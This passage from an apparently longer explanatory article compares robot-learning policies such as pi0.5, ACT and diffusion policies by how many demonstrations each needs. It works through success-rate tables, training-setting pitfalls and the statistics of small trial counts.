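| 12 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 1 of 40 (3%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 25 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 11 of 40 (28%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 50 | 27 of 40 (68%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| 100 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 37 of 40 (93%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 200 | 29 of 40 (73%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 15 of 40 (38%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

With 12 demonstrations, $\pi_{0.5}$ did far better than the other policies. Its gripper closed on the ball in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 6 of 60 for ACT. This is strong evidence for the general idea behind the nut video, that a pretrained policy can learn something useful from about a dozen recordings. The result is more impressive because the balls' positions varied.

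But SmolVLA is also a pretrained VLA, and it succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a policy learns from so little data.

The table also shows that how 12 demonstrations compare with 100 depends on the policies chosen. $\pi_{0.5}$ with 12 demonstrations succeeded in 40% of trials, while a diffusion policy with 100 succeeded in 20% and ACT with 100 succeeded in 93%. The diffusion policy did better with 50 demonstrations than with 100. Reporting only $\pi_{0.5}$ with 12 and the diffusion policy with 100 would be misleading, because it would look like laboratory confirmation of the comparison of 13 demonstrations with 100.

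A more useful comparison is the number of demonstrations each policy needs to reach the same success rate. By interpolation between the rows, ACT would need about 40 demonstrations to match the 40% that $\pi_{0.5}$ reached with 12, and the diffusion policy would need about 35. To match the 70% that $\pi_{0.5}$ reached with 25, ACT would need a little over 70. In each case $\pi_{0.5}$ needed roughly a third as many demonstrations, which is a large reduction but smaller than the nearly eightfold one from 100 to 13.

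The factor of three is a rough estimate. With 16 successes in 40 trials, the true rate for $\pi_{0.5}$ could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. ACT would need about 25 to 60 demonstrations to match those rates, so the factor could be anywhere from two to five. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in ACT's own results.

### Diffusion policies that never moved

The diffusion policy's column comes from a second attempt. In the first, the arm never started in 106 of 110 trials:

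| Demonstrations | Successes with the original recordings | Successes with trimmed recordings | Trials with trimmed recordings in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 25 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 50 | 0 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| 100 | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 200 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Cowling traced the problem to the start of the demonstrations, where the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. The policy had apparently learned to stay in the starting position. After Cowling cut out these idle stretches, the number of trials in which the arm never started fell to 15 of 150. To check that nothing else had changed on the robot, Cowling retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new policies. It failed to start in 9 of 10 trials.

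A possible reason is how far ahead each policy predicted. The diffusion policy predicted 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds, so early in most demonstrations the correct output was to stay still for all 48. ACT predicted 100 actions, or 3.3 seconds, which usually included the beginning of the movement, and its arm always started. SmolVLA predicted 50 actions and failed to start in 94 of 200 trials. But $\pi_{0.5}$ also predicted 50 actions, was trained on the same untrimmed recordings, and started every time, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation.

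If the length matters, VLA-JEPA could be affected too. Its chunks contain only seven actions, so with a short pause at the start, several training targets would contain no movement. Nobody has tested this on VLA-JEPA, but trimming the recordings takes almost no effort.

Zheng's figure of 100 may also depend on whether the recordings began with a pause, because a diffusion policy that needs 100 demonstrations with a pause might need far fewer without it. Zheng didn't say in the comment how the recordings began, and few people would have thought to check.

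The dip at 100 demonstrations has another cause, the training seed. Cowling trained the diffusion policy twice on 100 demonstrations, with different seeds. The first policy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, while the second failed all 10 and did so again when retested. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed did better than the first. As with VLA-JEPA's fine-tunes, training with another seed may help more than recording more demonstrations.

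### The same model at 4% and 65%

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the fine-tuning method mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Cowling first used low-rank adapters, training 2.7 million of the model's 4.1 billion weights. These policies succeeded in 4 of 110 trials (4%). Cowling then trained the whole action head, with 693 million weights, and kept the vision-language backbone frozen. These policies succeeded in 130 of 200 trials (65%). Both versions used the same demonstrations, number of training steps and learning rate.

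The adapters could probably learn the task. In a small trial with 100 demonstrations, raising their learning rate tenfold increased successes from 0 to 5 out of 10. But if Cowling had stopped after the first attempt, he would have reported that a small network trained from scratch beats a large pretrained one with 25 or more demonstrations.

LeRobot's team had just spent weeks getting VLA-JEPA to work and knew its settings well. Zheng was using a different method more than a year earlier. Much of the gap between 13 and 100 could come from differences in how well they set up the training.

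### What the study leaves open

Cowling gave every policy of the same kind the same number of training steps, regardless of dataset size. A policy with 200 demonstrations therefore trained on each one about a seventeenth as often as a policy with 12. On the largest dataset, $\pi_{0.5}$ went through the data only about twice, so its success rate may have levelled off near 70% because it needed more training. For this reason, Cowling doesn't claim that more data stopped helping, or that ACT is better in general with 100 demonstrations.

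Another problem is that Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux but tested the policies in dimmer light. $\pi_{0.5}$ had the dimmest light, at 117 to 209 lux, compared with 223 to 394 for ACT. Cowling also knew which policy was running when scoring the trials. A later check against the recordings changed 27 of the 1,340 scores, so scoring bias is probably a minor concern.

The larger limitation is that the comparison covered one task, with one arm and one operator. Other comparisons on inexpensive arms have favoured pretrained policies more clearly. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found that the stronger pretrained VLAs generally beat ACT, although the results depended heavily on the task. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) trained every policy on the same 500 demonstrations across several tasks, and the fine-tuned VLAs generally outperformed policies trained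 from scratch.

These results don't necessarily contradict Cowling's. When one dataset covers several tasks, each task has only some of the demonstrations, and a policy trained from scratch also has to learn to tell the tasks apart. Pretraining seems to help most when demonstrations are scarce. Whether a policy trained from scratch catches up with 100 demonstrations probably depends on the task.

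### Pretrained models differ as well

The benefit Cowling measured is specific to $\pi_{0.5}$, and other pretrained models can need several times as much data. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six VLAs on the four LIBERO suites with different numbers of demonstrations. They ran 400 simulated trials for each saved version of a policy, more than 550,000 in total, so chance affects the results much less than in tests on a physical arm.

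Their numbers cover all ten tasks in a suite together. A budget of 50 means about five demonstrations per task, and with a budget of 5, at least half of the tasks have none. These are the best success rates on LIBERO-Spatial for five of the models:

| Demonstrations for all ten tasks | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$ | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.6 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
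| 25 | 75.0% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 63.0% | 73.0% | 30.8% | 60.5% |
| 432 (full dataset) | 97.2% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

All five look equally good when trained on the full dataset, but with 50 demonstrations the best succeeds three times as often as the worst. VLA-JEPA's published 97.2% on LIBERO also comes from training on the full dataset, so it is almost no guide to how the model would do with 13.

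Across the suites, $\pi_{0.5}$ needed two to five times fewer demonstrations than $\pi_0$ to reach the same success rate. The two models share an architecture and differ mainly in pretraining. On the long tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ did better with 25 demonstrations (63.5%) than $\pi_0$ with 100 (49.8%). If a difference mainly in pretraining can produce a ratio of four or more between two VLAs, a ratio of eight between a VLA and a diffusion policy isn't absurd, but it would need to be measured.

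However, more pretraining doesn't reliably reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs. GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 are newer than N1.5 and had more pretraining data, but N1.5 needed fewer demonstrations on three of the four suites. This makes it hard to guess where VLA-JEPA would rank. Its structure resembles that of N1.7, which was among the weaker models when data was scarce. But the two models were pretrained very differently, and pretraining seems to matter more than structure here.

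These budgets are also hard to translate into demonstrations of a single task, because the ten tasks share a robot and many of the same movements, so a demonstration of one task also helps with the others. A model trained on 13 demonstrations of a single task has only those 13 from which to learn how the arm moves. Simple division ignores this difference. Thirteen demonstrations per task would be 130 for ten tasks, which is more than any of the reduced budgets, so by that count $\pi_{0.5}$ needs fewer than 13 per task.

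Chand and Villa Floran also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one's score from those same trials, which makes their percentages slightly too high. Cowling tested only the final version of each policy.

Their experiments with freezing may help explain why $\pi_{0.5}$ levelled off in Cowling's study. When they froze its backbone, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 94.2% to 46.0% with 50 demonstrations, and from 97.2% to 74.0% with the full dataset. Cowling's better version also had a frozen backbone. With 25 or more demonstrations, it nearly always reached the ball but often failed to hold on to it. If the backbone couldn't adapt to the close-up view of the gripper, more demonstrations might not have helped much. Cowling lists this as one possible explanation, alongside too little training.

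Freezing the backbone changed the results of the three newer GR00T models by at most six points. Chand and Villa Floran suggest this is because those models' backbones were also largely frozen in pretraining, so their action heads had learned to work with fixed features. VLA-JEPA's backbone and action head were trained together, as the $\pi$ models' were. This is a reason to be cautious about LeRobot's sample command for new robots, which freezes the backbone. However, nearly all of Sam and Tsetserukou's VLA-JEPA policies did well in simulation with frozen backbones, but they weren't short of data, and freezing hurt $\pi_{0.5}$ most when data was scarce.

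### How far the task decides the number

One model can need ten demonstrations for one task and thousands for another. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to move a chess king with an SO-101 arm. An instruction names two squares, such as e4 and a5, and the policy has to find both, pick up the king and set it down upright. In simulation, they tested each policy in 1,000 trials:

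| Simulated demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% |
| 316 | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% |
| 3,200 | 39.7% |
| 10,000 | 60.2% |

The board has 64 squares, which makes 4,032 possible moves, so 100 demonstrations cover only a small fraction of them. The king also topples if the gripper is a few millimetres off centre, and the plastic arm can bend by up to 2 centimetres under load. The nut task needs similar precision, but in the video the policy's target was mostly in one place.

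The physical chess experiment also shows how much earlier training can hide behind a small number. Kripner and Straka fine-tuned two versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same recordings from the physical arm. One was the released model, and the other had already trained on the 10,000 simulated chess moves:

| Physical demonstrations | Released $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ after simulated chess |
|---|---|---|
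| 32 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 128 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| 256 | 5 to 10 of 25 | 14 to 17 of 25 |

Both policies in the second row were trained on 128 demonstrations of the physical task, but one works most of the time and the other hardly ever does. VLA-JEPA's earlier training was less specialised, since DROID contains a wide range of tasks on a different arm, but the same caution applies when comparing its demonstration count with that of a policy that had no earlier robot training.

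The first row is less reliable than the others because both of its policies trained for only 2,000 steps. In simulation, no policy succeeded at all with fewer than about 4,000 steps, however much data it had. With more training, the released model might have managed a few moves after 32 demonstrations.

The benefit of robot pretraining disappeared with enough data. When Kripner and Straka trained on all 10,000 simulated demonstrations, the version without pretraining succeeded in 59.5% of trials and the version with it in 60.2%. The older $\pi_0$ reached 77.7% with its own standard settings, although it had needed far more data than $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO. A model's ranking with thousands of demonstrations therefore doesn't reliably predict its ranking with a dozen.

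They also found that lowering the learning rate to zero over the last tenth of the training steps raised success by up to 31 percentage points. Two people could train the same model on the same recordings and get very different results because of this one setting.

Simpler tasks can need very little. *VLMs are Native Action Models* fine-tuned four VLAs on six tasks with a UR3 arm, with 30 trials per task. OpenVLA-OFT's results came up earlier, and those for $\pi_{0.5}$ vary just as much:

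| Task | 10 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cucumber | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up a block | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a laptop | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Push a drawer closed | 47% | 67% | 100% |
| Put a banana on a plate | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Fold a towel | 0% | 30% | 80% |

After ten demonstrations, the same model on the same arm succeeded at one task 70% of the time and never succeeded at another. If Zheng's task was even slightly harder than the nut task, that alone could explain a large difference in the number of demonstrations.

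None of these six tasks requires fitting parts together. The paper's closest match to the nut is putting a ring on a peg, which doesn't involve turning the ring or catching a thread. With 30 demonstrations of that task, $\pi_0$-FAST succeeded in 53% of trials and OpenVLA in 43%. A policy that screws on a nut reliably after 13 demonstrations would be doing much better than those policies, unless the fixed position makes the task a lot easier, which it may well do.

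Changing the scene also had a large effect. The demonstrations for the six tasks already included varied positions, but unfamiliar objects and new arrangements reduced the average success of $\pi_{0.5}$ with 50 demonstrations from 96.7% to 40.2%.

The same paper shows why the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of effort. In one of its tests, Qwen-3.8-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion weights, controlled a robot without any demonstrations. The model received camera images with the gripper's axes drawn on them, along with a measured distance, and wrote each movement as text. It succeeded in 79% of trials on the six tasks, slightly more than $\pi_{0.5}$ after 30 demonstrations. The effort went instead into calibrating the cameras, measuring depth and running a much larger model. On the harder tasks, including the ring and peg, Qwen generally failed until it had trained on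 demonstrations.

### No such test of VLA-JEPA

There appears to be no published experiment that trains VLA-JEPA on different numbers of demonstrations and measures its success. Cowling, Chand and Villa Floran, and Kripner and Straka do not include one. Neither does *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares seven policies, including ACT, the diffusion policy and five VLAs, on twelve physical tasks with 50 demonstrations each. *JEPA-VLA* describes training on 100 demonstrations of a physical task and on a fifth of them, but it covers a different model with a similar name.

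The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ make the nut video more believable, because they show that a good pretrained policy can do a simple task fairly often after 10 to 12 demonstrations. They don't confirm the video, though, because VLA-JEPA may not be such a policy. The weak results of SmolVLA and the newer GR00T models with little data are a reason not to assume that it is.

### What a few successes can show

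Even a success rate for the nut would mean little without enough trials behind it. If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of succeeding in all of $n$ trials is $p^n$. The usual exact 95% interval excludes any rate for which that chance is below 2.5%, so its lower end is

$$p_{\min} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

For ten successes in ten trials, this gives 0.69. A perfect score is still compatible with a policy that fails almost a third of the time:

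| Trials, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |

The exact figures depend slightly on the method. Cowling uses Wilson intervals, which give 72% for ten out of ten.

The first row applies to a video of one success only if it shows the team's only attempt. If the team might have made up to five attempts and published one that worked, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^5$, and the lowest plausible success rate drops to 0.5%.

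A perfect score can be misleading. One of Cowling's ACT policies, trained on 100 demonstrations, succeeded in all ten standard arrangements of the balls but in only six of ten new ones, though the new ones may have been a little harder.

Repeating the same ten arrangements doesn't give the same result either. Cowling compared twelve pairs of runs, with the policy unchanged within each pair, and the number of successes differed by an average of two out of ten. In 40 of the 120 repeated trials, the outcome changed the second time. If each trial had succeeded at random at the policy's average rate, regardless of the arrangement, about 44 outcomes would have changed. A success with the ball in one place is therefore only slightly better evidence that the policy will succeed there again than that it will succeed with the ball elsewhere.

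Comparing two policies takes more trials than judging one. Cowling calculates that with ten trials each, two policies have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Eight successes against two would be enough, but six against one would be borderline. With 40 trials each, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could still be due to chance. The gap between $\pi_{0.5}$ and ACT exceeded that threshold with 12 demonstrations but not with 100.
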